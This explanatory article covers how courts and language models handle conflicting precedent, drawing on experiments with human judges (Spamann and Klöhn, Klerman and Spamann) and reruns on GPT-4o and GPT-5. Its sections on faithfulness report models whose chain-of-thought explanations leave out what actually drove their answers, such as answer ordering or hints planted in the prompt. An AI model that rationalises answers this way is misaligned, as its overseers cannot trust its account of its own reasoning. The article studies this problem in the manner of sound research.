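# How language models decide legal questions on which precedent conflicts, and whether their stated reasons match their answers

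## What conflicting precedent is, and what it means for reasons to match an answer

A precedent is an earlier court decision that a judge uses as a reason for deciding a later case. In common law systems such as those of the United States and England, lawyers argue largely from precedents, which sometimes conflict. A judge must then follow one line of decisions and explain why. People now put the same kind of question to large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the models also reply with an answer and a justification with citations. Researchers have studied which line of precedent models follow, how easily legally irrelevant details change their answers, and whether the cited authority helped produce the answer. The last question concerns what research on language models calls faithfulness.

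### How precedent binds

US federal courts form a hierarchy. District courts hold trials, thirteen courts of appeals (the "circuits", most of which cover a group of states) hear appeals from them, and the Supreme Court sits above them all. A higher court's decisions bind the courts beneath it, which lawyers call vertical stare decisis. Horizontal stare decisis is a court's practice of following its own earlier decisions. *Conflicts of Precedent* (Dickman, 2020) describes how this works in the circuits. Panels of three judges hear most appeals, and each panel must follow the decisions of earlier panels in the same circuit until the Supreme Court or the circuit sitting en banc (broadly, all its active judges together) overrules them.

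Authority that a court must follow in this way is binding. A ruling from outside the chain, such as one by a neighbouring circuit, is persuasive authority, which a court may consider and reject. Even in a binding decision, only the holding binds, which is the rule or ruling the case stands for. Other remarks in the opinion are dicta. For example, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a US Supreme Court case on computer crime, the government relied on a sentence from a 2016 decision in which the Court had loosely paraphrased the statute in dispute. The justices replied that they did not have to follow the paraphrase because the earlier case had not addressed the point.

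A court that does not want to follow a precedent has two options. It can distinguish the precedent, which means accepting it as law but finding that the new facts differ in a way that matters to the rule. If it has the power, it can instead overrule the precedent, which then stops being law.

It is not always clear whether a precedent still binds, because the Supreme Court sometimes undermines a circuit's precedent without overruling it. Dickman found that the circuits have different standards for abandoning such precedent. An Eleventh Circuit panel may do so only if the Supreme Court's decision is "clearly on point", while in the Second Circuit a decision that "casts doubt" on the precedent can be enough. Panels can therefore reach different conclusions about the same ruling. After a 2017 Supreme Court decision restricted damages suits against federal officers, a Sixth Circuit panel held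 that its circuit's older, more generous precedents still bound it, while a D.C. Circuit panel held that the decision had superseded its own circuit's precedents.

### Four situations that look alike

The phrase "conflicting precedent" covers several situations, and they ask different things of whoever has to decide.

Some precedents only appear to conflict, because the rank of the courts or the dates of the decisions resolve the conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example from trade-secret law. In Case 1, the plaintiff had taken security measures but had also disclosed the secret to outsiders, and the product could be reverse-engineered. The plaintiff won. In Case 2, the plaintiff had taken security measures and the product could be reverse-engineered, but the defendant had obtained the secret by deceit.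 The defendant won. Case 3 has all four features. It differs from Case 1 only in the deceit, which helps the plaintiff, so Case 1 implies that the plaintiff should win. But it differs from Case 2 only in the disclosure, which helps the defendant, so Case 2 implies that the defendant should win.

The facts alone cannot resolve this conflict, so courts apply the principle that the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. Suppose that the English Court of Appeal decided Case 1, a county court decided Case 2, and Case 3 is before the High Court. County court decisions are not binding, so the High Court must follow Case 1 and find for the plaintiff. If the UK Supreme Court decided both earlier cases instead, its later ruling overrules its earlier one, because that court is not formally bound by its own decisions. A lawyer or model that reports an unresolved conflict in either situation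 is mistaken.

A circuit split is a disagreement between federal courts of appeals on the same question of federal law. The circuits are equal in rank, and a later decision in one does not displace an earlier decision in another. The split lasts until the Supreme Court or Congress settles the question, or until the circuits on one side change their position. Meanwhile, the law differs from place to place, and whether a court can choose between the competing positions depends on where it sits.

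In a divided decision, several judges of one court rule on a case and at least one dissents. This does not necessarily mean that precedents conflict, because the judges may accept the same earlier cases but disagree about a statute's wording or what the facts show. The majority's ruling binds lower courts as fully as a unanimous one would. Studies use divided decisions as a sign that a question is hard, but a question can be hard without conflicting precedent.

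Finally, states can have different rules. Some US states bar an injured person who was partly at fault from recovering anything, while most reduce the award in proportion to that person's fault. Each state's highest court has the last word on that state's law, so each rule is correct in the states that use it. When an accident has links to two states, the court must decide which state's law governs, not, at least officially, which rule is better.

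### A split worked through: "exceeds authorized access"

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes anyone who obtains information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. The Act defines exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to a computer to obtain information that one is "not entitled so to obtain". For two decades, courts disagreed about whether this definition covers a person who is allowed to open a file but opens it for a forbidden purpose.

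On the broad rule, breaking an employer's policy on why staff may look at data is enough to commit the offence. On the narrow rule, the person must take information from a part of the computer that is closed to him. The US Supreme Court illustrated the difference with an employee who may open Folder Y but not Folder X. Taking a file from Folder X is an offence on either rule. Taking a file from Folder Y to help draft a resume for a competitor is a crime under this statute only on the broad rule.

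An acquaintance working with the FBI offered Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database. Van Buren ran the search with his own valid credentials, though his training had told him not to use the database for personal purposes. A jury convicted him of computer fraud, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

His appeal went to the Eleventh Circuit, which had adopted the broad rule in *United States v. Rodriguez* (2010), a case about a Social Security employee who looked up 17 people for personal reasons. In *United States v. Nathan Van Buren* (2019), the panel acknowledged that other circuits had rejected *Rodriguez* and quoted two of them. It upheld the computer-fraud conviction because neither the Supreme Court nor the full circuit had displaced the precedent, and so "we must continue to follow it". That is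 the right answer for a court bound by one side of a split, and it would have been even if every judge on the panel had preferred the narrow rule. The Supreme Court reversed in June 2021. Two months later, the Eleventh Circuit vacated the conviction in *United States v. Van Buren* (2021), noting that circuit precedent had earlier "required that we affirm".

By contrast, the Second Circuit had no ruling of its own when *United States v. Valle* reached it in 2015. It described the question as one of first impression that had "sharply divided" the other circuits. The facts resembled Van Buren's. Valle was a former police officer convicted of using police databases in a plot to kidnap a woman, according to the National Law Review's *"Cannibal Cop" Decision Deepens Circuit Split On Federal Hacking Statute* (2016). Justia's summary, *United States v. Valle* (2015), reports that the court found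 the statute's text, history and purpose permitted both readings. The court therefore applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and overturned the computer conviction.

Five years later the Sixth Circuit reached the same result for a different reason. In *Royal Truck & Trailer Sales v. Kraft*, a civil suit against two departing salespeople, Readler (2020), writing for the court, based the narrow rule on the plain text and said that lenity was unnecessary. Both courts were free to choose either rule, and both chose the narrow one, the first because it found the text ambiguous and the second because it found the text clear. Other circuits, equally free when they first faced the question, had chosen the broad rule.

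Before June 2021, no precedent dictated an answer for a court bound by neither side, and a competent opinion could reach either result. An opinion could still be wrong about the law of precedent, for instance by treating another circuit's ruling as binding or by overlooking the split. Describing the split also takes some judgment. The US Supreme Court cited decisions from four circuits on each side, while Readler counted a fifth, the Eighth, on the broad side. He also noted that the Seventh Circuit relied on agency law, reasoning that an employee's authorization ended once he used the information improperly.

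The arguments that settled the matter were mostly about the word "so". The government read it as covering any explicit limit on the circumstances in which a person may obtain information, wherever that limit appears. The majority of six justices read it as referring to the one manner of obtaining information that the definition had already mentioned, which is through a computer that the person may access. On that reading, a person either can or cannot enter a given area of the computer, and their motive is irrelevant. The government objected that "so" would then add nothing. The majority answered that the word prevents an employee who hacks into a personnel file from pleading that he was entitled to request the same file on paper. Three justices dissented, arguing that the word "entitled" makes the lawfulness of access depend on the circumstances.

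The ruling makes this split a clear example of conflicting precedent but a poor test of a model. A model whose training data run past June 2021 was very probably trained on the outcome and much commentary about it. If a tester tells such a model to decide as a Georgia trial court in 2019 and it acquits, the later ruling may have influenced the answer. If it convicts, it may have applied the rule that bound Georgia courts or reproduced the actual 2019 opinion from its training data.

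### Four questions about stated reasons

Stated reasons are the justification that a judge or a model gives for an answer, including any citation. A model often gives them as a chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes before its final answer. It can also give them after the answer, as when a user asks for a verdict and then an explanation.

- Is the cited authority real? Models can produce a plausible case name and volume number for a decision that no court ever issued.
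- Is it good law? *Rodriguez* is a real decision, but its broad rule stopped being good law on 3 June 2021. A lawyer would also ask here whether the decision binds the court in question or is merely persuasive.
- Do the reasons entail the answer? The broad rule together with Van Buren's conduct entails guilt. Nothing comparable entails the choice of the broad rule in a court that is free to choose, so entailment in a split usually runs from the chosen rule onwards.
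- Did the reasons influence the answer?

Legal research answers the questions about existence and standing, and careful reading answers the one about entailment. The question about influence concerns the process that produced the answer. It is the only one of the four about faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasons reflect that process. When reasons are instead supplied for an answer already fixed on other grounds, they are usually called post-hoc rationalisation.

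Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, divide faithfulness into four requirements. The steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its negation would change the outcome. The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning. The account must be complete, meaning that it discloses every critical cause, though not every internal computation. And the reasoning should be sound by the standards of the field, such as logic or legal rules. Barez and colleagues call these requirements jointly necessary, yet they also concede that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. The concession seems right, and it is a good reason to treat entailment and influence separately.

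In this invented example, a model's reasons pass every check but the last. A tester asks the model to decide a case as of 2018, for a federal court in a circuit that has not ruled on "exceeds authorized access". A hospital clerk with access to all patient records looked up her neighbour's out of curiosity. The case description mentions that the clerk is raising three children alone. The model acquits her and cites *Valle*, a real case that was good law in 2018. Its rule entails acquittal because the clerk had permission to open the record. The tester then deletes only the sentence about the children. The model now convicts and cites *Rodriguez*, which is also real, was in force in its own circuit in 2018, and entails conviction.

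Neither opinion mentions the children. Sympathy may have led the model to choose the *Valle* rule, and the rule may then have led it to acquit. In that case, the citation to *Valle* would be an incomplete explanation, but the rule would still have affected the answer. To check, the tester restores the children to the facts and removes *Valle* and the narrow rule from the model's materials. If the model still acquits, on some other ground, then *Valle* had very little effect on the answer.

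### Why the text does not show which reasons counted

Each of the clerk's two opinions, read alone, looks exactly like an honest application of precedent. Likewise, a model that followed *Valle* can write the same words as a model that acquitted out of something like sympathy and then looked for a case, so a reader can't tell from the words which of the two wrote them.

The evidence that models' stated reasons can fail to match their answers comes largely from outside law. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues review, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the ordering. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues put an answer in the prompt.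 Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These are older models, and other researchers have cautioned that tests of this design can overstate unfaithfulness. Still, the results show that a model's explanation of its own answer can't be taken on trust.

A model's written reasoning can sometimes be visibly unfaithful to how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that computed the long side of a triangle as 16 and then, without comment, carried on with the correct value of 13, so the written steps did not produce the result. But coherent reasoning is not evidence enough that an account is faithful, because a model can write coherent steps whether or not they produced its answer.

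Conflicting precedent removes most of the remaining clues about whether a model's stated reasons match its answer. In arithmetic, a wrong answer is a sign that something other than the stated steps may have produced it, but an open circuit split has no wrong answer. Judges have written careful opinions on both sides, so a model trained on them can give good reasons for whichever result it reaches. The same problem arises with human judges. Nobody can tell from the opinions in *Valle* and *Royal Truck* whether lenity and plain text persuaded those courts or whether both simply thought it absurd to make breaking an office computer policy a crime.

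A losing party who wants grounds for an appeal may need little more than real and valid authority that supports the result. Anyone who wants to predict how the model will decide the next case also needs to know whether the cited authority influenced the answer. If it didn't, the citation is no guide to what the model will do when the authority changes. To find out, researchers have to alter the authority, the facts or the model's internal computation and see whether the answer changes.

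## Experiments on human judges: what moved their decisions and what they wrote

Before anyone tested language models this way, researchers ran experiments on human judges in which they changed the authority or the facts to see whether the decision changed. The results give a baseline for comparison with models. If judges also cite authority that had little to do with their decisions, this defect is not unique to models.

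Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016) reports the most directly relevant experiment. They gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. They independently varied the precedent each judge received and the defendant's character, which had no legal bearing on guilt.

### One appeal, two precedents, two defendants

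The judges, who were at Harvard for a training programme, were asked to sit as appeals judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each received an iPad with a statement of agreed facts, a brief from each side, the trial judgment, a statute and one precedent. Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix* reproduces the task in full.

The defendant was the most senior officer in the army of a state bordering Bosnia. He had overseen deliveries of ammunition, fuel and spare parts to an armed group in the Bosnian war and arranged for its officers to stay on his army's payroll. He knew the group was shelling and sniping at civilians. The trial chamber convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes and sentenced him to 27 years in prison.

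The tribunal's statute makes aiding and abetting a crime but does not define it. The prosecution argued that it was enough to knowingly give help that had a substantial effect on the crimes. The defence argued that the help must also be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Both sides accepted that this general's help was not specifically directed at them, so a judge who adopted the defence's rule had to acquit.

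Some judges received the precedent *Vasiljević*, in which the tribunal's Appeals Chamber had described aiding and abetting as acts "specifically directed" to assist a crime. The chamber had used the phrase only in passing, while explaining a different form of liability, so the prosecution could dismiss it as dicta. The other judges received *Šainović*, in which the chamber had reviewed the case law at length and rejected specific direction as a requirement. The defence could distinguish that case because the accused there had helped soldiers of his own army and had been at the scene. The briefs gave both decisions the same date, two weeks after the trial judgment, so neither was more recent.

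Half the design concerned the defendant. Ante Horvat was a Croat who had expressed deep regret at the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković was a Serb who had told the trial chamber that his "only regret about the war is that too few of Serbia's enemies died". Both had given the armed groups the same help and knew the same amount about the crimes. Remorse can affect a sentence, but the judges had to decide only guilt.

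The legal question came from a real conflict of precedent. In *Šainović*, one panel refuted another panel's ruling in *Prosecutor v. Perišić*, the real case behind the experiment, according to a later paper by the same research group (discussed below). The researchers edited *Šainović* to hide the existence of *Perišić*, so each judge had to decide whether to follow a single precedent rather than choose between two conflicting ones.

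### What the judges decided

Spamann also surveyed law professors, who predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant, but the defendant mattered more in the judges' decisions. The table shows how many judges affirmed the conviction, counted from the individual decisions in the *Online Appendix*.

| | Horvat (conciliatory) | Vuković (unrepentant) | Both defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
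| *Vasiljević* (favours acquittal) | 3 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 |
| *Šainović* (favours conviction) | 4 of 11 | 7 of 7 | 11 of 18 |
| Both precedents | 7 of 17 | 13 of 15 | 20 of 32 |

Judges affirmed Vuković's conviction 87% of the time and Horvat's 41%, a gap of 45 points. Spamann and Klöhn report that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The precedent made a difference of three points in the wrong direction, with judges affirming more often when it favoured acquittal.

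The finding about the defendant is more reliable than the finding about the precedent. With groups of 14 and 18 judges, a rough 95% confidence interval for the precedent's effect runs from about 37 points in the wrong direction to about 31 points in the right one. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of 20 points, so it found no detectable effect but did not show that the precedent had none.

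In three of the 32 decisions, the judge recorded an acquittal but argued for conviction. The appendix marks these as probable slips in entering the answer. Correcting them reduces the gap between the defendants to 40 percentage points (9 of 17 against 14 of 15). Under a standard exact test, chance alone would still produce a gap at least that large only about 2% of the time. The correction also makes the precedent look even less influential, because two of the three judges had received *Vasiljević*.

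Reports of the experiment also differ on how many judges took part. The 2016 discussion paper gives 32, and the appendix has 32 entries. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) gives 31, as does *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), which repeated the experiment on a language model. The later seven-country paper counts 29 US judges. The discrepancy does not threaten the main result, because the gap would still be about 37 points without three judges who had acquitted Horvat.

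### What the judges wrote

Each judge had to submit a short statement of reasons. Twenty of the 32 judges discussed the precedent, and according to the appendix's coding, ten of them followed it and ten did not.

In Vuković's case, ten of the eleven judges who discussed the precedent treated it in the way that led to conviction. All five who discussed *Šainović* followed it, and five of the six who discussed *Vasiljević* declined to. There was no such pattern in Horvat's case, where three of six followed *Šainović* and one of three followed *Vasiljević*. These groups are very small, and which judges discussed the precedent was not random. But the results are what one would expect if some judges decided first and dealt with the precedent afterwards.

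The opinions of two judges who voted to convict Vuković show how little the written reasons reveal about what moved a decision. One judge was given *Vasiljević* as precedent and wrote that any requirement of specific direction in it "is dicta, not necessary to the decision". The other was given *Šainović*, conceded that its rejection of the requirement was also dicta, and wrote that "this dicta should be transformed into decisional law". Both positions are respectable, since a court may adopt dicta that it finds persuasive and the discussion in *Šainović* was much more thorough, so a reader who saw only one of the opinions would have no reason to distrust its stated reasons.

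The judges who acquitted Horvat also gave legal grounds. One wrote that dropping the specific direction requirement would allow strict liability for waging war. Another accepted that *Šainović* had rejected the requirement but still acquitted, reasoning that general logistical support to an army was not a substantial enough contribution to its crimes.

Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges' written reasons never mention the defendant's characteristics. The one near-exception is a judge who voted to convict Horvat and dismissed his remorse, complaining that he had not disciplined officers or condemned the crimes at the time, "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over". No judge cited Horvat's remorse as a reason to acquit or Vuković's contempt for the tribunal as a reason to convict.

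### Why the evidence is about the group

Each judge was randomly assigned one defendant, so the two groups should have been alike in other respects, apart from chance differences. In Horvat's group, 41% affirmed. At that rate, about six of the 15 judges in Vuković's group would have affirmed, but 13 did. On that estimate, about seven of the 13 decisions to affirm depended on who the defendant was, yet this appears in none of the written reasons. Barez and colleagues would therefore call the reasons, as a set, incomplete, because they leave out something that affected the decisions.

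Nobody can identify the seven judges who convicted Vuković but would not have convicted Horvat, because each judge decided the case once, for one defendant. A judge who convicted Vuković relying on *Šainović* may have been one of the six who would have convicted Horvat too, and that judge's stated reasons may be complete and honest. Asking the same judges to decide again with the other defendant would not identify the seven, because they would remember the first case and realize what was being tested.

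The result also does not imply that any judge was insincere. A judge's dislike of Vuković may have made the prosecution's reading of the precedent seem more convincing, and the judge may then have convicted because of that reading. The cited precedent would then have influenced the decision, as *Valle* may have in the hospital clerk example. The experiment cannot distinguish this from a judge choosing the verdict first and then looking for a citation. The iPads logged which documents each judge consulted and when, but not when the judge reached a decision.

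There is also some doubt about what moved the judges. The two defendants differed in nationality, remorse, later career and the side they fought on. The towns differed too, and some judges may have known more about the siege of Sarajevo, in Vuković's version, than about the shelling of Mostar, in Horvat's. The briefs also ended differently, with a plea of regret for Horvat and a denunciation of Vuković. "Sympathy" is a convenient name for all these differences, none of which bore on whether aiding and abetting requires specific direction.

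The artificial conditions probably affected the results. The judges worked alone, on an unfamiliar body of law, with an on-screen countdown. One wrote only that there had not been enough time to form a judgment, and the data include that entry as an acquittal. Another deferred to the trial court and added that with normal time the outcome "could have been completely different". A third convicted Vuković after stating, wrongly, that the statute itself required specific direction. Judges who are short of time or unsure of the law may rely more on their impression of the defendant than they would in their own courtrooms.

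Law students reacted differently to the same materials. When Spamann and Klöhn gave the experiment to 91 students at elite US law schools, the students' decisions were strongly associated with the law but not with sympathy. Their reading patterns and written reasons also differed from the judges'. Experiments on students are therefore a poor guide to what judges do. One possible explanation for the differences is that students treat such a case as an exam in which they are supposed to apply the precedent, while experienced judges are more comfortable setting a weak precedent aside.

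### The same appeal in seven countries

Both precedents in the US experiment were weak. One was dicta and the other was distinguishable, so a judge could properly have disregarded either. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues addressed this problem in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging Around the World?* (2020) by adding a precedent as strong as they could make it. They published the study as *Judges in the Lab* in 2021.

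The study covers 299 judges: 74 in Germany, 47 in China, 43 in France, 42 in India, 33 in Brazil, 31 in Argentina and 29 in the United States. Outside the United States, some judges received a disguised version of the *Perišić* ruling, an acquittal on the same facts as the case before them. The researchers kept the two defendants and added a sentencing task, whose instructions used a prison sentence of 10, 25 or 40 years as an example.

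All the effects were modest and in the expected direction. Judges affirmed the conviction six percentage points less often with the disguised *Perišić* than with *Šainović*, and five points less often with *Vasiljević* than with *Šainović*. Affirmance rates for the two defendants differed by nine points. By chance alone, differences at least this large would occur 16% and 19% of the time for the two precedent comparisons, respectively, and 6% of the time for the defendants. The example sentence had the clearest effect. Judges who saw a longer one tended to impose a longer term.

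The estimate for precedent is again imprecise. Its confidence interval includes both no effect and a fourfold increase in the odds of affirming, which would raise an affirmance rate of 60% to 86%. Spamann and colleagues emphasize that precedent's effect is probably not much larger than that of the defendant's character, which should have no bearing on guilt. Their interval for the ratio of the two effects runs from 0.3 to 2.6, so precedent may have mattered much less than the defendant's character or more than twice as much.

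The larger sample also makes the 45-point gap in the first experiment look exceptional. The nine-point gap across the seven countries includes the US judges, so the gap among the other 270 was presumably smaller than that. US judges may be unusually responsive to a defendant's character, but it is at least as likely that the first experiment overestimated the effect, as small studies with striking results often do.

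Citing the precedent was only weak evidence that a judge had followed it. Among judges who mentioned it in their reasons, the differences between precedents roughly doubled, to 10 and 11 points, but could still be due to chance. Time spent reading the precedent was no better as evidence. According to the computers' logs, US judges spent a larger share of their time on it than all but one other national group, but they affirmed the conviction more often when it favoured acquittal.

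Judges from India and the United States, the two common law countries in the sample, showed no stronger precedent effect than the others. Spamann and colleagues note that the Chinese judges were the exception and did respond to precedent, although China has no common law doctrine of binding precedent. With seven countries in the sample, one such result could be chance. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann 2019) analyses the Chinese judges separately.

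Binding precedent can still constrain judges. Spamann and colleagues point out that every US court has respected *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 Supreme Court decision that made same-sex marriage a constitutional right, including courts that had earlier ruled the opposite way. A lower court that defied it would face reversal, and everyone agrees on what the decision means. The Eleventh Circuit panel that followed *Rodriguez* in Van Buren's case was under a similar constraint. The experiment removed the threat of reversal and left the judges to interpret an earlier decision of their own court. They were closer to a court free to choose a side in a circuit split, which is where the stated authority seems to have had the least influence.

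### An accident case with a rule or a standard

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case in which the laws of two states differed. An ordinary American lawsuit like this is a fairer test for American judges than an appeal from The Hague. Klerman and Spamann registered their hypotheses in advance, which left them less room to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

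The judges had to decide which state's law governed the claim. Some applied a rule, *lex loci delicti*, under which the law of the place of the accident governs. Others applied a standard, the "most significant relationship" test, under which the judge weighs each state's connections to the parties and the events. Klerman and Spamann set the case in a court in Wyoming or South Dakota, used Kansas and Nebraska for the place of the accident and the parties' common home, and made either the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic. Each judge saw one of the eight combinations.

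If the law determined the outcome, swapping Kansas and Nebraska should have reversed the judges' choice of law, most reliably under the rule. Klerman and Spamann found "at best weak evidence" that the law mattered or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. In their August 2019 draft, they had claimed "stronger evidence" that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but they withdrew that claim in the published version.

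They found no sign that judges favoured the more sympathetic party, so they did not reproduce the war crimes result, though an injured motorist and a careless driver probably arouse weaker feelings than an unrepentant general. In a January 2021 draft, however, Klerman and Spamann report that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. These judges may have cared more about whether an injured person would be paid in full than about who the plaintiff was.

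An article by Klerman, whose abstract appears in the Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Paper on Bias in Choice of Law*, combines this experiment with a database of real vehicle accident cases and finds some bias towards plaintiffs in both state and federal courts. The similar result in real litigation makes it harder to attribute the judges' behaviour to the experimental setting.

The judges who had to apply the standard tended to reach the result that the *lex loci* rule would have given, according to Klerman and Spamann's summary in a blog post by Lutzi (2023), also titled *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*. This may not be a mistake, because a standard leaves room for judgment and a judge could reasonably give great weight to the place of the accident. The rule leaves much less room, but decisions under it were still less predictable than the two researchers had expected. Eric Posner,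 in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, attributes part of the inconsistency to occasional factual or legal errors.

This case involved a conflict between the laws of two states, so it did not test how judges resolve conflicting precedents. It also tested only the judges' decisions, not their stated reasons. It does suggest that the weak influence of law in the war crimes appeal was not due only to foreign law or weak precedents. In a review of the field, *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, Holste and Spamann (2023) found few direct experiments on the influence of law and called the effects "puzzlingly weak". Spamann is an author of the main experiments, so other research groups still need to confirm the finding.

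They also warn against inferring how much law influences judges from experiments that test only for bias. If a study finds that sympathy explains a tenth of the variation in judges' decisions, the other nine-tenths could be due to law or to influences that nobody measured.

### Judges who disagreed about politics and agreed about statutes

The strongest evidence that legal training does discipline decisions comes from *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016), which tested whether people interpret statutes to suit their cultural values. The participants were 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Each answered questions about their values, gave views on disputed risks such as climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, and decided two statutory interpretation problems, one about littering and one about disclosing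 information.

The problems were designed to provoke people into taking sides, and members of the public divided along cultural lines. The students did too, only modestly less. The judges' and lawyers' values made no such difference to their answers, yet the same judges were as divided as everyone else about climate change and marijuana. Kahan and colleagues conclude that training and experience give lawyers a specialised perception of which features of a case matter, and that this protects them from the influence of their values only while they are reasoning about law.

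The result is hard to reconcile with the view that judges simply decide cases according to their politics. It conflicts less with the war crimes experiment, because the two tested different influences. Kahan and colleagues looked for disagreement between judges with different values. An unrepentant war criminal may repel conservative and liberal judges alike, and that shared reaction would not appear as disagreement between them.

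The task was also different. Spamann and colleagues point out that earlier experiments on judges, including Kahan's, used short case summaries, did not ask for reasons, and did not vary the law. Kahan's judges agreed with one another more than members of the public did, but the experiment did not test whether their answers would change if the statute changed.

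## The same experiments run on language models

A judge who has decided the war crimes appeal for one defendant cannot decide it afresh for the other, but a language model can decide every version of a case many times because it has no memory of an earlier conversation unless the user supplies it. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago reran both the war crimes appeal and the accident case on models. Ori Katz and Eyal Zamir used short case descriptions in which a legal rule and fairness favor different outcomes.

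Posner and Saran concluded that GPT-4o is a formalist, meaning that it decides by the rule or precedent and disregards sympathy and the fairness of the result. The three studies together support the narrower claim that when the law in the prompt determines the answer, the better recent models usually give that answer. None of the studies made a model choose between conflicting precedents.

### The war crimes appeal with GPT-4o

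In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. According to *AI jako soudce*, an article about the research in the Czech magazine Computertrends, the model received the facts, the legal arguments, the statute and a summary of earlier decisions, and had to affirm or reverse the conviction. As in the original experiment, the precedent favoured either conviction or acquittal, and the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic.

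Posner and Saran report that GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on the defendant. The US judges' decisions had differed by 45 points between the two defendants, with no detectable effect of precedent. The model resembled the law students who had decided the same appeal.

Both precedents were weak, though, and a careful judge could have set either aside. A model that acquits when the file contains *Vasiljević* and convicts when it contains *Šainović* may have weighed the authority of each, or it may have adopted whatever rule was in the prompt. Either process would produce the same verdicts in this experiment. Distinguishing them would require a file containing both cases, or one plainly worthless case.

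The judges' task also differed from the model's. The original researchers hid the conflicting *Perišić* ruling from the judges to keep a real conflict of precedent out of the test. Editing the file does not remove the ruling from GPT-4o's training data, which very probably included the tribunal's published judgments. GPT-4o may therefore have had information about the conflict. If so, that information did not outweigh the precedent in the file.

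### Prompts meant to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge

Posner and Saran then changed the instructions to see whether they could make GPT-4o as sensitive to the defendant as the judges were. They describe these attempts in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), in a summary that the language model Claude drafted and they edited.

One prompt asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule. A model that has learned that judges respond to a defendant's character, but treats character as irrelevant when deciding the case itself, should predict different rulings for the two generals. GPT-4o's predictions still followed the precedent. Spamann and Klöhn had published the judges' results in 2016, so their paper may well have been in the training data, but GPT-4o's predictions did not reflect those results.

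Another prompt explicitly told GPT-4o to consider sympathy, but its decisions still followed precedent. Posner and Saran report that even when GPT-4o acknowledged sympathetic factors, it "would invariably dismiss them as legally irrelevant". This was legally correct because the only issue in the appeal was guilt, and a judge given the same instruction could properly have responded the same way.

Other prompting strategies did no better. The January 2025 version of Posner and Saran's paper reports "little success" in making the model act more like the judges, and the abstract revised in October reports "no success".

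According to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French article on their second study, Posner and Saran later suggested two reasons the prompts might have failed. The first is that models learn from judicial opinions, in which judges do not always give their real reasons, and from textbooks that describe judges as following the law and never making it. The judges' opinions in the original experiment fit this suggestion, since they did not mention the influence of the defendant's character. A model trained on many such opinions would learn to write, and perhaps to decide, as though character had no effect. The second is that developers have built in safeguards, including one that seems to favour the rule of law.

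Both suggestions are conjectures. The summary drafted by Claude goes further and describes the formalism as "deeply embedded in its architecture", but failed prompts cannot establish that. Training on legal texts, hidden instructions from the developer, or badly chosen prompts could each have produced the same failure. Katz and Zamir, who included GPT-4o among their models, found that similar prompts did have some effect.

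### The accident case with seven models

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated the accident case with GPT-5. The model took the role of a judge in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened, or in South Dakota, which uses the "most significant relationship" standard. Posner and Saran counted a South Dakota decision as lawful if it applied the law of the state where both parties lived. That scoring rests on Klerman and Spamann's assumption about what the standard requires, as the French article explains.

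GPT-5 reached the lawful result every time, while the 61 federal judges had done so 52% of the time. Computertrends also gives the results for six other models.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 92% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
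| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 50% |

With 61 judges, the 95% confidence interval around 52% is roughly 40% to 65%, so chance in which judges took part cannot explain the gap between them and GPT-5. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard, and when the accident was in Kansas rather than Nebraska, but chance could account for either difference. In two of the eight versions of the case, both set in Wyoming, every judge followed the law, but each version had only seven or eight judges.

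In the accident case, as in the war crimes appeal, GPT-5 applied the law more reliably than the judges did. In the appeal, the judges were also more influenced by sympathy than GPT-5 was, but in the accident case sympathy had no detectable effect on either.

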